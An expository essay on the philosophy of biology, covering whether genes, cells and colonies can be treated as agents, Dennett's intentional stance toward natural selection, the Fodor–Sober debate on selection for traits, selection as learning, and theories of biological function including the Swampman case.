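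Wilson doubts that unity of purpose can settle which entity is the agent. If unity must be complete, hardly any organism qualifies, since conflicts like the one between a plant and its mitochondria are common. If partial unity is enough, one could still treat the plant as the agent and say that it tolerates its mitochondria's behaviour, much as people live with conflicting desires.

Wilson is probably right that unity is a matter of degree. But treating the mitochondrial genes as agents leads to further predictions, whereas saying that the plant tolerates male sterility does not. Genes in the cell nucleus travel through pollen as well as seeds, so they would benefit from restoring male fertility, and biologists have found nuclear genes that do this in many of the affected species.

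Wilson's example of the red fire ant is harder to decide. Workers with one version of a gene called *Gp-9* kill queens that have two copies of the other version, which they probably recognise by smell. One can describe the first version as eliminating its rival, but the whole worker also does the killing, and Wilson asks why she should not be the agent. The answer depends on whether killing queens reduces the worker's own inclusive fitness. If it does not, her genes have no conflict that would require treating one of them as a separate agent.

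Biologists who treat genes as agents disagree about what a gene is. Richard Dawkins's "selfish gene" is a type of gene, made up of all its copies in every body. Gardner prefers to treat each physical piece of DNA as the agent, because copies of the same type can have different interests depending on whether they came from an animal's father or mother.

### Prediction and paranoia

Gardner judges agential thinking by whether it helps scientists form hypotheses and derive predictions. It does not matter to him that most organisms have no goals in the ordinary sense, just as physicists use perfectly straight lines and biologists who study rabbit populations use equations that allow for fractions of a rabbit. He adds that people solve some logical problems much better when the problems are about agents with goals.

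The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who introduced the term "agential thinking" in 2009, thinks it is dangerous that this kind of thinking comes so easily. People find stories about agents so satisfying that once they have one, they are reluctant to accept an explanation that isn't a story. He calls the habit of seeing a strategy behind every product of evolution *Darwinian paranoia*, a phrase he borrowed from Richard Francis. Dennett replied that he had looked in Godfrey-Smith's book for cases in which this habit had misled biologists and had found none.

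The first danger Veit (2021) proposes in *Agential thinking* is that agential language makes certain hypotheses hard to think of. In still broth, the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* evolves mutants that make a glue. The glue holds them together in a mat at the surface, where there is more oxygen. Other mutants then appear that live in the mat without making glue, and when they become too common the mat collapses. Biologists called these mutants "cheats" and thought of them as a problem that any group of cells had to solve. But Paul Rainey and Benjamin Kerr suggested in 2010 that the cheats might also be useful, because they can swim away and found new mats. In an experiment published in 2014, Rainey and other colleagues found that groups whose life cycle included cheats became fitter than groups whose life cycle eliminated them. Veit notes that the biologist Corina Tarnita recommends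 neutral terms such as "producers" and "non-producers".

This shows that a loaded word can make people overlook a possibility, but it is weaker evidence against treating organisms as agents. Rainey and Kerr called the cells cheats in the same paper that proposed their idea. One can also state the idea in agential terms, by saying that the mat uses the cheats as seeds. Veit acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether the mistake was to think about agents at all or to give these cells the wrong role.

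His second danger, which he takes from Godfrey-Smith, is a return to *essentialism*, the belief that living things divide neatly into kinds with fixed natures. Natural selection needs only new individuals that resemble their parents, and nothing has to last. But an agent that pursues a goal over many generations has to last that long. Bodies do not, so anyone looking for such an agent tends to settle on genes, which last as copies. Evolution then seems to be about a few permanent things surviving through superficial changes.

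Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, give a clearer example of agential thinking going wrong. Biologists once believed that a worker bee's role was to serve the queen and raise her offspring. This belief hid a more complicated relationship, in which the workers collectively control the queen. Similarly, in the 1960s V. C. Wynne-Edwards explained many kinds of animal behaviour as being for the good of the group, and critics objected that he had ignored selection among the individuals within each group.

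In both cases biologists chose the wrong agent or the wrong goal, and other biologists corrected them partly by asking what individual animals stood to gain. Agential thinking is safest when it produces a testable prediction, as it did for the wasps. If a story about what an animal wants would fit any behaviour, it is open to Godfrey-Smith's charge.

### Cells, organs and colonies

If genes can sometimes be agents, other parts of an organism might be too. *Cognition all the way down* (Levin and Dennett, 2020) argues that biologists should understand cells, tissues and organisms as "agents with agendas (even if unthinking ones)". Levin, a biologist who studies how bodies develop and repair themselves, later co-wrote *Cognition all the way down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025), which proposes measuring cognition by how efficiently a living system searches for solutions. On this view, a cell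 shows some cognition if it has far more possible responses than it could try, yet finds a good one much sooner than a random search would.

In *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, Watson (2023) asks whether a whole is more of an agent than its parts, rather than whether a cell or an animal is an agent in any absolute sense. The whole is more of an agent if its parts are organised so that the system can accept a short-term loss for a long-term gain, like a walker who moves away from her destination to get round a wall.

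DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) argue in *Biological agency* that biologists should do without the idea of agency, because natural selection and feedback already explain why organisms seem to pursue goals. In their view, saying that a wound heals because the body aims to heal it adds nothing testable and does not explain why some wounds fail to heal. When a stem cell dies instead of developing into another type of cell, they see no way to tell which outcome was its goal. DiFrisco told Quanta Magazine (2026) that agency is a psychological concept, traditionally used to talk about human behaviour.

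They also reject the argument that because human agency evolved gradually, bacteria must have a little of it. Birds' ability to fly evolved gradually too, but it does not help to say that their wingless ancestors could fly slightly.

The science writer Philip Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, complains that DiFrisco and Gawne chose a broad target. They mainly attack the claim that organisms have a capacity for agency which neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. Hamilton made no such claim about wasps. He used an imagined goal to work out what selection would favour, and DiFrisco and Gawne's objections do not affect that method. Their objections are more damaging to talk of agency in cells and tissues that leads to no measurement or prediction, though Chis Ciure and Levin do at least propose something to measure.

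Bourrat and Barron try to bring some order to the dispute by asking two separate questions. One is whether an entity is even a candidate for having goals. To find out, they imagine isolating it and putting it down somewhere else in its normal environment. If it could maintain itself and reproduce for a time, it is a candidate. If it could do so only in a particular position within something larger, any goal belongs to the larger thing. Their verdicts include these:

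| Entity | What would happen if somebody moved it | A candidate? |
|---|---|---|
| Gene | The cell would generally not copy it, and might destroy it | No |
| Chromosome | The cell could still copy it inside the nucleus, but not outside | Only within the nucleus |
| Cell | Many types would survive and some would divide, but a long motor neuron would not | Often |
| Organ | It would usually die unless a surgeon reconnected it | Rarely |
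| Organism | It would usually survive and could reproduce | Usually |
| Honeybee colony | It would prosper, as it does when beekeepers move hives | Yes |

Some genetic elements are better candidates for agency than ordinary genes. An autonomous *retrotransposon* is a stretch of DNA that codes for the proteins needed to copy it and insert the copy elsewhere in the genome, so Bourrat and Barron count it as a candidate agent within the cell. Other retrotransposons depend on proteins that the autonomous ones supply, and are candidates only when those proteins are present.

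The result therefore depends on the environment, and Bourrat and Barron admit that choosing one is partly arbitrary. Organoids, small organ-like structures grown from stem cells, fail the test because they survive only in certain parts of a laboratory. The test can also give odd results. A honeybee worker finds flowers and tells her nestmates where they are, which looks more like pursuing a goal than anything a skin cell does. But she soon dies away from her colony, so the test would classify her as a part rather than a candidate.

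Their other question is whether mentioning a goal improves an explanation, which it can do even for things that fail the first test. A full mechanical account of the heart would fill a book, but for many purposes it is enough to say that the heart is for pumping blood. Biologists can likewise say that a gene's goal is to make copies of itself if this helps them find or summarise a result. For example, the *t* haplotype could not maintain itself outside its place on a chromosome, but treating it as an agent explains why mice carry it even though it harms them.

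For most cells in a body, it makes little difference whether biologists treat the cell or the body as the agent. Gardner observes that when a white blood cell swallows a bacterium, biologists can say either that the cell is maximising its own inclusive fitness or that the body is fighting an infection. Since the body's cells are almost genetically identical, both descriptions lead to the same predictions.

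Most workers in a honeybee colony are half-sisters, because the queen mates with many males. Workers sometimes lay unfertilised eggs, which would develop into males, but other workers eat most of them. A biologist who treated the colony as a single agent because it passes the relocation test would have no reason to expect either behaviour.

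## Treating natural selection as a designer with a mind

Biologists sometimes treat natural selection itself as an agent, as when they say that Mother Nature gave wasps their habits for a reason. Okasha thinks this tends to mislead, but Dennett thought biology could not do without it. Benzon (2015), in *Dan Dennett, “Everybody talks that way”*, quotes an interview from the late 1990s in which Dennett said that "the whole process of natural selection is also an intentional system". He meant that people understand selection best by treating it as though it chose designs for reasons, not that it is conscious.

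### Reasons that nobody had

When a predator comes near their chicks, some ground-nesting birds flutter away from the nest as if they had a broken wing, and the predator follows in the hope of an easy meal. *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances* (von Bülow, 2014) quotes a 1983 passage in which Dennett writes out the reasoning that would justify this display. The predator will soon find the chicks unless something distracts it. It would chase the parent only if it thought it could catch her, and it would think so if she seemed unable to fly, so she should pretend to be injured.

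Dennett doesn't believe that any bird ever thought this. But the display evolved because it deceives predators, so the reasoning explains why birds perform it. He calls a good reason like this, which no mind ever represented, a *free-floating rationale*. He asks who recognised the reason if the bird did not, and answers that it was Mother Nature, "that is to say: nobody".

A newly hatched cuckoo tries to roll the other eggs out of the nest, which leaves it with no rivals for the food its foster parents bring. The chick surely doesn't know this. Dennett thinks researchers have to find out how much of the reason for a behaviour is the animal's own, and he assigns the rest to Mother Nature. By contrast, a man who fakes a limp to lure a guard away from a door has the whole reason himself.

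Looking for such reasons can suggest explanations that a purely physical description would miss. Many animals, from fish to human beings, have nerve circuits that respond strongly to patterns with a vertical axis of symmetry. Plants and landscapes rarely have such symmetry, so before there were buildings, an animal would mostly have seen it in another animal facing it. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg therefore suggested that the circuit in effect alerts an animal that something is looking at it, which would explain why fish respond by turning towards the pattern and preparing to flee. Dennett calls this explanation speculative, but he thinks anyone who described the circuit as a mere symmetry detector would have missed what it is for.

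Dennett compared natural selection to a mind, but he held that it has no foresight or purpose and does not represent the reasons he attributes to it. He also thought it looks more intelligent than it is because biologists see only its successes. Evolution may have produced all the unsuccessful designs too, but those left no descendants to study.

### The enzyme that corrects errors

Dennett also argued that statements about selection behave like statements about belief. King George IV once wondered whether Walter Scott was the author of *Waverley*. Scott was the author, but it does not follow that the king wondered whether Scott was Scott. In most sentences, replacing a name with another name for the same thing does not make a true statement false. If Scott had a limp, then the author of *Waverley* had a limp. This does not work for reports of what people believe, want or wonder, because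 their truth depends on how the person thinks of the thing. Philosophers call such contexts *opaque*, and many have taken opacity as a mark of intentionality.

The philosopher Alexander Rosenberg applied this test to the language of biochemistry. When a cell builds a protein, one of its enzymes has to distinguish the amino acid isoleucine from similar ones, such as valine. A standard textbook explains that the enzyme "corrects its own errors", so that only about one in 3,000 gets through. Rosenberg pointed out that such statements are not opaque. If the enzyme removes valine, it also removes an amino acid with five carbon atoms, because valine has five carbon atoms. The enzyme does not represent valine as an error, so it does not literally correct anything.

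Dennett agreed about the enzyme but applied the test to the process that produced it. Cells can remove valine from this position because valine there spoils their proteins. If valine had done no harm there, selection would not have favoured an enzyme that removes it. So selection favoured the enzyme for removing errors and not for removing molecules with five carbon atoms, even if the errors and the five-carbon molecules are the same. Swapping one description for the other makes a true statement false, as it did with the king. Dennett concluded that Mother Nature "recognises" the errors as errors, though the enzyme does not.

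He thought that anyone who says eyes are for seeing must accept the same view, because the claim implies that selection favoured eyes for one of their effects and not for others. Biologists could avoid the language of choice by describing every birth and death in a lineage, but that description would be impossibly long and would leave out the pattern that lets them say what would have happened in other circumstances.

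### Filters and engineers

In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, Dennett (1993) reports the philosopher Jon Ringen's objection that natural selection lacks what a purposive system needs. A purposive system responds appropriately to new circumstances, and its purpose can be used to predict its response. Selection only filters the variants that turn up. A suitable variant tends to spread, but mutations do not occur because the population needs them.

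Dennett replied that nobody meets this standard, and he compared a perfectly purposive system to a bearing without friction. Some engineers are dull and follow habit, so they will adopt a good solution if it occurs to them but may never think of it. Others have brilliant insights. He saw only differences of degree among dull engineers, brilliant ones and natural selection.

Ringen and Dennett also disagreed about snails infected with a parasite that castrates them. According to Dennett, Ringen wrote that the principles of optimal design predict that the snails' best response to the parasite will emerge. Dennett answered that it may or may not emerge. The snails might die out and take the parasites with them, or both might survive in a cycle that never settles. This view of selection is more cautious than Ringen's, but it weakens Dennett's own proposal. The intentional stance is useful because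 it lets people predict that an agent will find the sensible move, and Dennett says that no such prediction is safe in this case.

His reply about dull engineers doesn't remove Ringen's contrast either. Even an engineer who tries every metal on the shelf knows what she is testing for. She can reject a design after sketching it, and she can make a part today that will be useless until next month. Natural selection can do neither, since it acts only on living organisms and favours only what helps them at the time. People may have acquired these abilities gradually, but that doesn't mean selection has a small amount of them.

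### Whether Mother Nature needs beliefs

Von Bülow tries to work out what Mother Nature's beliefs and desires would be. He finds no sensible goal for her if she is in charge of all living things, because she would be making foxes better at catching rabbits and rabbits better at escaping from foxes. So he considers a single population, where Mother Nature "wants" organisms that reproduce more successfully than their neighbours, and her "beliefs" are about what helps them do so. She believes that good eyesight helps in most places, but that eyes are a net disadvantage in a dark cave.

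We need to mention people's beliefs when we explain their actions, because those beliefs can be false. If a man drives towards a wall and presses the clutch, we can explain that he mistook it for the brake. Von Bülow argues that nothing similar happens with natural selection. Lightning might kill the few animals with the best eyesight, but it will not go on doing so for many generations. Biologists therefore never have to say that a trait spread because Mother Nature wrongly believed it would help. They can say that it spread because it helped, so her beliefs add nothing to the explanation.

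He exaggerates how reliable selection is. By the geneticist Motoo Kimura's standard formula, a new variant that lowers fitness by 0.1 per cent for each copy an animal carries has about a 0.4 per cent chance of taking over a population of 100, compared with 0.5 per cent for a variant with no effect. In a population of 10,000, the harmful variant has practically no chance. Traits can also outlast the conditions that favoured them. Hedgehogs still roll into a ball when a car approaches, but we can say that they evolved before cars as easily as we can say that Mother Nature mistakes the car for a fox. Nor did a harmful variant that spread by luck do so because anyone thought it useful. Von Bülow's conclusion therefore still holds.

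Von Bülow proposes a simpler *selection stance* in place of the intentional stance towards natural selection. The observer assumes only that a process keeps favouring more of some quality, and expects to find a lot of that quality in the long run. The stance also suits immune systems, which favour the antibodies that react most strongly to an infection, and computer programs that find solutions by repeatedly varying and selecting candidates. Von Bülow admits that it can't explain why a bird can save its chicks by pretending to have a broken wing. That requires considering what the predator wants and what it will believe. He therefore keeps the intentional stance for animals and drops it for selection. This seems to give biologists everything they need, because the display works by deceiving a fox, and treating selection as a mind that knows this doesn't help explain it.

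Von Bülow also holds that a reason can be real without anyone appreciating it. Feigning an injury draws predators away from nests, and would do so even if nobody had ever noticed. Benzon goes further and calls free-floating rationales redundant, because a biologist who has described the display and its advantages and disadvantages can predict nothing more by adding a rationale.

Benzon suspects that imagining the bird's reasoning helps because it lets people use mental abilities that evolved for dealing with one another. He compares it to the method of Irving Geis, an artist who studied large molecules by imagining himself walking through them. This helped Geis understand their structure without implying that molecules are buildings.

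Still, the idea of a free-floating rationale marks a distinction that biologists need. The display tires the bird, makes a noise and deceives the fox, but only the deception explains why the display evolved. Ringen thought that biologists could draw this distinction without supposing anything like a mind, but Dennett disagreed.

### Frogs, flies and zinnias

Fodor agrees with Dennett that the distinction seems to call for a mind, but draws a different conclusion. In *Against Darwinism*, he asks what a frog's habit of snapping at flies was selected for. In the frog's surroundings, small dark specks in the air are nearly always flies. A frog that snaps at flies and a frog that snaps at specks will therefore eat the same meals and leave the same number of offspring, so selection cannot favour one habit over the other.

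The two habits would lead to different results only in other circumstances. If most of the specks were airgun pellets, frogs that snapped only at flies would do better than frogs that snapped at every speck. So the claim that selection favoured snapping only at flies depends on what would happen in a world full of pellets. Fodor asks what could make such a claim true, and considers two answers.

On one view, a mind determines which of two traits that occur together is being selected for. Fodor imagines that Granny breeds zinnias to sell at the market, and that the zinnias that fetch the best prices also have elaborate roots. She is selecting for price and not for roots, because she has price in mind. If customers began to prefer zinnias with short roots, she would breed those instead. But natural selection has nothing in mind, and Fodor argues that Mother Nature cannot do the selecting because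 she does not exist.

The other answer is that there are laws about which traits are fitter. Fodor thinks there are none, because the value of a trait depends so much on circumstances. For example, there is no law that large animals are fitter than small ones, or the reverse, and the world contains many of both.

If both answers fail, nothing makes it true that selection favoured a trait for one property and not for another that always accompanies it. For example, hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. Fodor's argument implies that nothing could make it true that selection favoured hearts for pumping, as most people would say it did. In *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), he and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini concluded that there can be no general theory of adaptation.

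### Selection of and selection for

In 1984, the philosopher Elliott Sober distinguished selection *of* a trait from selection *for* it, using a child's toy that sorts balls by size. Each size has its own colour, so the toy also separates the colours. Fodor's loose retelling has round and square marbles instead, and a filter with round holes. All the round marbles are red, and none of the square ones are, so only red marbles fall through when the toy is shaken. There has been selection *of* red marbles, but the selection was *for* being round.

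Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, uses causes to distinguish selection of a trait from selection for it. There is selection of a trait if the individuals that have it are fitter on average than those that lack it. There is selection for the trait if having it *causes* individuals to survive and reproduce better. In the toy that round marbles fall through, painting the marbles green would not stop them, but making them square would. So there is a fact about which property the toy selects for, even though it has no mind.

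Fodor accepted that the structure of the toy settles the matter, and Sober asks why the structure of living things should not settle it too. An animal would live if its heart pumped silently but die if its heart thumped without pumping. Biologists often have good evidence of this kind, such as evidence that selection has favoured resistance to the insecticide DDT in crop pests.

Biologists can also separate traits that always occur together. Sober (2010) explains in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* that if two genes never appear apart in the wild, laboratory researchers can disable one, then the other, then both, and compare how well the animals do. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini accept this method in everyday life. They say that someone who wonders whether the whisky or the ice in her drink is making her tipsy can try each without the other. Sober replies that selection for a trait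 is the same sort of causal fact, so they can't allow science to find every other kind of cause but not this one.

Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini accepted that one of two linked traits may be the cause of success, but denied that natural selection, as biologists understand it, could distinguish that trait from the other. Both traits do become common under selection. But biologists already have a term, *hitchhiking*, for the spread of a gene that lies close to a useful one. In *On Fodor on Darwinian Evolution*, Stevan Harnad replies to Fodor that such traits are no problem for Darwin's theory. Neutral traits can persist alongside the useful ones they are linked to until they happen to do harm.

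In a later exchange with Sober, Fodor said that the book's main thesis was only that there can be no *theory* of selection for traits. Sober agreed that there is no law about large and small animals in general, but replied that there are laws that specify the circumstances. For example, in a population that mates at random, where sons and daughters take the same resources to raise and males outnumber females, there will be selection for producing daughters. Biologists call such laws models, and they support claims about what would happen elsewhere, which is what Fodor had asked for.

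Fodor compared the search for a theory of adaptation to a search for a theory of getting rich. People get rich by inheritance, hard work, robbery and luck, which have little in common. Sober thinks a theory doesn't need a common feature. Gravity and electric charge have separate laws, but physics has a single account of how forces affect a moving body, whatever their source. Similarly, biologists can have one model for sex ratios and another for altruism, along with a general account of how selection changes a population once it is at work.

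This causal test answers much of Fodor's question about the frog. Swallowing a dark speck benefits a frog because the speck is food, and its darkness adds no nourishment. So there was selection for catching food and not for catching dark specks. It is a separate question whether this tells us what the signal in the frog's brain is about.

Sober's distinction is also a serious problem for Dennett's argument about the enzyme. Dennett inferred from the opacity of "selected for" that selection resembles a believer, but statements about which property caused something are opaque too. The marbles fell through because they were round and not because they were red, although the round marbles were the red ones. Exchanging the two descriptions makes a true statement false, as it did with George IV, though only a filter is involved. The opacity of "selected for" therefore shows that some properties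 of a trait caused its success and others did not, but not that selection recognises anything.

Dennett's remaining argument was practical. He told Ringen that biologists have difficulty working out which effect selection favoured in the past, and that they get round this by assuming good design and asking what the design was for. This is often true of extinct animals, whose organs nobody can alter to see what happens. But the argument gives biologists a reason to imagine a designer when trying to make discoveries, not a reason to think that selection is anything like one.

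### Selection and Bayes' rule

Other researchers compare natural selection to a learner instead of a designer, and in one respect the comparison is exact. Suppose a population contains three types of beetle, and offspring are always the same type as their parents. Each type's share of the next generation is its present share multiplied by its fitness (here, its average number of offspring), divided by the sum of these products for all three types.

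| | Type A | Type B | Type C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share now | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Fitness | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Share × fitness (total 1.7) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Share in the next generation | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

This is the same calculation as Bayes' rule. Suppose a doctor assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three possible diagnoses. She then gets a test result that has a probability of 0.1 under the first diagnosis, 0.2 under the second and 0.3 under the third. By Bayes' rule, her new probabilities should be 0.29, 0.35 and 0.35. (Fitness, unlike a probability, can be greater than 1, but only the ratios affect the answer.) After ten generations, type C makes up over 97 per cent of the beetles, much as the doctor would become nearly certain of the third diagnosis after ten independent results of the same kind.

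The parallel extends to Ringen's point about filtering. Selection cannot increase a type that has no members, just as evidence cannot raise the probability of a hypothesis that starts at zero. New types come from mutation, which has no counterpart in Bayes' rule.

However, many things that do not learn also follow this formula. If a woman has three savings accounts that pay different rates of interest, each account's share of her money changes in the same way. The account with the best rate will eventually hold nearly all of it, but her savings have not learned which rate is best. Unlike the doctor's hypotheses, which are about her patient, a type of beetle is not about anything. So biologists can use mathematics from the theory of learning, but the formula does not show that a population has beliefs.

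### Where a goal is missing

Among these beetles, the average number of offspring rises from 1.7 to about 2.1 in the next generation and 2.4 in the one after, then approaches 3. But selection need not raise average fitness when an individual's success depends on what others do, as it did for the wasp mothers. Raising average fitness is therefore not a general goal of selection, though the beetles alone might suggest that it is.

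The *prisoner's dilemma* is a game for two players, each of whom either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, they get 3 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose that animals meet in random pairs, that each animal's payoff is its number of offspring, and that offspring behave as their parents did.

If *x* is the proportion of cooperators, a cooperator scores 3x on average, because it gets points only when it meets another cooperator. A defector scores 5x + (1 − x), or 1 + 4x, which is always 1 + x more than a cooperator. The population average is 1 + 3x − x², which is 3 when everyone cooperates and 1 when nobody does. The table starts with one defector in every hundred animals.

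| Generation | Cooperators (per cent) | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 2.99 |
| 5 | 88 | 2.87 |
| 8 | 58 | 2.40 |
| 10 | 25 | 1.70 |
| 13 | 0.2 | 1.01 |

Average fitness falls in every generation, so anyone who assumed that selection aims to raise it would predict the opposite. Saying instead that selection "wants" whichever type has more offspring to become more common fits the result but only restates how selection works, much like saying that a clock is trying to move its hands exactly as it does.

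A better sign of a goal would be a detour, as when the walker moved away from her destination to get round a wall. Selection does not take such detours. A population of defectors would be three times as fit if all of them cooperated, but a single cooperator among them gets 0 while most of the others get 1, so its type dies out.

Selection will favour cooperation if cooperators meet one another often enough. Sober gives a general condition for a simple kind of altruism, in which an animal gives up an amount of fitness *c* to raise its partner's fitness by *b*. Altruism tends to spread when *r* is greater than *c*/*b*, where *r* measures how much more likely an altruist is than a selfish animal to have an altruistic partner. The payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma above do not fit this pattern, but a similar calculation gives a threshold of one half. If more than half the animals always meet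 their own type and the rest meet at random, cooperators spread and average fitness rises to 3. So selection raises or lowers average fitness depending on who meets whom, whereas an agent that wanted a high average would have tried to change who met whom.

### Whether evolution can learn

*How Can Evolution Learn?* (Watson and Szathmáry, 2016) makes a stronger claim than the parallel with Bayes' rule, arguing that learning theory is relevant to evolution. Learning theory explains how a system can use past experience to guide its future behaviour by making many small adjustments. Biologists had thought this irrelevant to evolution, which they regarded as an uninformed process, but Watson and Szathmáry think that new formal results connecting evolution with learning should change their minds. The University of Southampton, where Watson works, reports their view that evolution can show some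 of the same intelligent behaviour as neural networks, which could better explain why its products look so intelligently designed.

The claim depends on evolution changing how organisms develop, and so which variations are likely to arise. Suppose an animal's front and back legs are under separate genetic control, and a mutation lengthens each pair in one birth in a thousand. Both pairs will lengthen together in only one birth in a million. Now suppose the animal's ancestors lived through many changes of habitat, some favouring four long legs and others four short ones, and a single gene came to control all four. Matching changes will then occur in one birth in a thousand, so past selection has made a useful kind of variation a thousand times more common.

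This requires no foresight. The shared gene could have spread because it gave animals of the time matching legs, and its effect on later mutations would be a by-product. Similarly, a child who has learned to recognise dogs from many examples can recognise a new one without having foreseen it.

If this happens widely, Ringen's description of selection as only a filter is incomplete, because what passed through the filter before affects what reaches it next. But the mutations still do not respond to present needs. If the animal began to live by jumping and needed long back legs and short front ones, the shared gene would make the right mutation less likely. Past selection can make useful mutations more likely only in conditions that resemble those the population's ancestors met.

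Dennett, following the psychologist Jonathan Schull, allowed for another way a species might test its options. If individual animals can adjust their bodies or habits during their lives, some may find a good solution before any mutation produces it. Selection can then favour genes that make the solution easier to reach. Biologists call this the *Baldwin effect*. However, individual animals do the exploring, and some may well have goals of their own.

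In *Evolution and Learning*, Livnat and Papadimitriou (2016) responded to Watson and Szathmáry with the phrase "used together, fused together". It echoes the slogan that brain cells which fire together wire together, a summary of Hebbian learning. A mutation can fuse two genes into one. If genes that work together were more likely to fuse, mutation would depend on how organisms had used their genes.

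The case for evolution as a learner rests largely on formal analogies, which apply models and results from one theory to the other. Such models can show that a process structured like evolution is able to learn, but not how much such learning has shaped real organisms. To find that out, biologists would need to compare the mutations that arise in lineages with different histories. In 2025, Chis-Ciure and Levin proposed measuring a search by how far it outperforms a random one, which could serve as a scale for this comparison. On that scale, the shared gene makes the search for matching legs a thousand times more efficient and the search for mismatched legs less efficient.

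DiFrisco and Gawne objected the same year that talk of agency adds nothing testable to natural selection and feedback. Their objection is also a fair challenge to the claim that evolution learns, which adds nothing if it means only that populations adapt. Experimenters could test the claim with bacteria, however, if it means that a lineage that has often switched between two habitats should adapt faster the next time it switches.

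Learning in this sense would not give a population a goal. If past selection had made mutation more likely to produce defectors, the animals in the prisoner's dilemma would still reach an average fitness of 1, only sooner.

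## What a part is for, and whose purpose it serves

Natural selection favoured hearts because they pump blood, not because they thump, and no mind was needed for this. Many philosophers think this history also determines what hearts are for. Some use the same idea to explain how thoughts can be about things, since a thought can be mistaken much as a heart can malfunction. Dennett concluded that our thoughts derive their meaning from natural selection, much as the words in a book derive theirs from writers and readers.

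### Two theories of function

In 1976 Larry Wright proposed that Z is the function of a thing if the thing's presence results in Z and the thing is there because it does Z. Hearts circulate blood, for example, and animals have hearts because hearts circulate blood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a case that this formula gets wrong, in which a man grips an electrified pole and the current prevents him from letting go. The current flows through him because he is gripping the pole, and he is still gripping it because the current flows, so the formula implies that his grip has the function of conducting electricity. Wright later added that the effect must be some kind of benefit.

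Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoid the problem by requiring a history of selection. On their *selected-effects* account, a part's function is roughly the effect for which earlier parts of the same type were selected. Hearts spread because they pumped blood, so pumping is their function. The man's grip has no such history.

In 1975 Robert Cummins proposed a different account, which does not depend on history. An investigator picks something that a system can do and works out what each part contributes to it. A body can deliver oxygen to its tissues, and the heart contributes by pumping, so pumping is the heart's *causal-role* function. It would still be the heart's function if bodies had come into existence yesterday.

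The two accounts disagree about a heart too diseased to pump. On the selected-effects account, its function is still to pump, because pumping is what caused its ancestors' hearts to spread, and it is failing to perform that function. On Cummins's account, a part's function is something it can actually do, so this heart no longer has the function of pumping and isn't failing to perform any function. Some of his supporters reply that biology does not need the idea of malfunction. Others say that a heart malfunctions if it differs from what is statistically normal, but then an epidemic that damaged most people's hearts would make the damaged ones normal.

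In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan adds that people who explain Cummins's approach often use examples that assume a purpose. For instance, they compare a functional analysis to a circuit diagram. But the maker of a clothes dryer supplies a circuit diagram because the dryer may one day stop working as the diagram shows, and the owner will then need to know how it was meant to work.

More than two centuries before Darwin, William Harvey knew that the heart's function was to pump blood. This seems to be a problem for the selected-effects account, but Millikan and Neander can answer that they are not defining the ordinary meaning of "function". People could recognise water long before anyone knew its chemical composition, and Harvey could likewise recognise a function without knowing what made it one. Physiologists can still use Cummins's method to explain how a body works, whatever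 its history, but the selected-effects account explains more clearly what it means to say that a heart is *supposed* to pump.

### The panda's thumb

A panda strips the leaves from bamboo by gripping the stalk with an enlarged wrist bone that looks like a thumb. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould made it a famous example of how evolution adapts the parts available. Darwin had similarly argued that if a man builds a machine out of old wheels, springs and pulleys, only slightly altered, we can still say that he designed it specifically for its present purpose.

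On the selected-effects account, the bone acquired a new function when selection began to favour larger wrist bones because they helped pandas to grip. Penguins' flippers have lost the function of flying, even though their ancestors' wings became common because they were good for flight, so some philosophers count only recent selection. Selection can continue after every animal has the trait, because it still removes mutations that would spoil it.

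It is hard to say exactly when a new function begins. Sober imagines that the first *Stegosaurus* with plates along its back got them by mutation, and that they happened to cool it. Selection had not yet favoured the plates, so he prefers to call them an adaptation for cooling only in the animal's descendants. This is odd, because the plates cooled the first animal just as well. Cummins could say that cooling was their function from the start.

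### A man with no history

The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a more extreme case in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp, and by coincidence the molecules assemble into an exact duplicate of Davidson. This *Swampman* walks and talks just as Davidson would, and Davidson's friends notice no difference. But he has no ancestors and no past, so on the selected-effects account his heart isn't for pumping blood. If the meaning of thoughts also depends on a history of selection or learning, he has no thoughts about anything, even though he seems to talk sensibly. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* describes an informal survey of the author's colleagues, in which this case was their most important reason for rejecting such theories of meaning.

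The philosopher Fred Dretske responded by imagining that a freak storm in a junkyard produces a replica of his old car, a Tercel, but the needle on what looks like its fuel gauge never moves. Nobody designed this gauge to measure fuel or do anything else, so it can't be broken. People may call it broken out of habit, because in real life things as intricate as cars and hearts always have a history of design or selection.

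Millikan and Neander reply that intuitions about Swampman are no more decisive than intuitions about a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Most people who knew no chemistry would call the liquid water, but they would be wrong. Similarly, if, on the best theory, thoughts depend on history, then Swampman's states only resemble thoughts.

Millikan also argues that nobody could reasonably expect an accidental creature to go on behaving rationally. She compares the creature to a sheet of paper with a few ink marks in one corner that match the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm. It would be reasonable to expect the rest of the sheet to match the rest of Stockholm only if somebody had drawn a map. Similarly, a little rational behaviour is good evidence of more to come only because selection, or something selection produced, designed the creature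 to be rational.

This explains why we rely on history when we predict what people will do, but it does not show that being rational consists in having the right history. Swampman has all of Davidson's dispositions, so anyone who expected him to give a sensible answer would be right. His brain also works exactly as Davidson's does, unlike Block's look-up machine, which produced sensible replies by a very different process from ours.

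The replies are more convincing about Swampman's heart than about his mind. His surgeon would lose little by giving up the selected-effects sense of "function", since she could still explain in Cummins's terms how his heart keeps him alive. But if he looked at a ripe tomato, it would presumably seem to him that something red was in front of him, and this already seems to be a state about something. Dretske was willing to say that Swampman would not be conscious at all, which is hard to believe of somebody with a working human brain. Still, some of Swampman's thoughts would be mistaken on any theory. He could not really remember Davidson's childhood, and the house he thought of as home would not be his.

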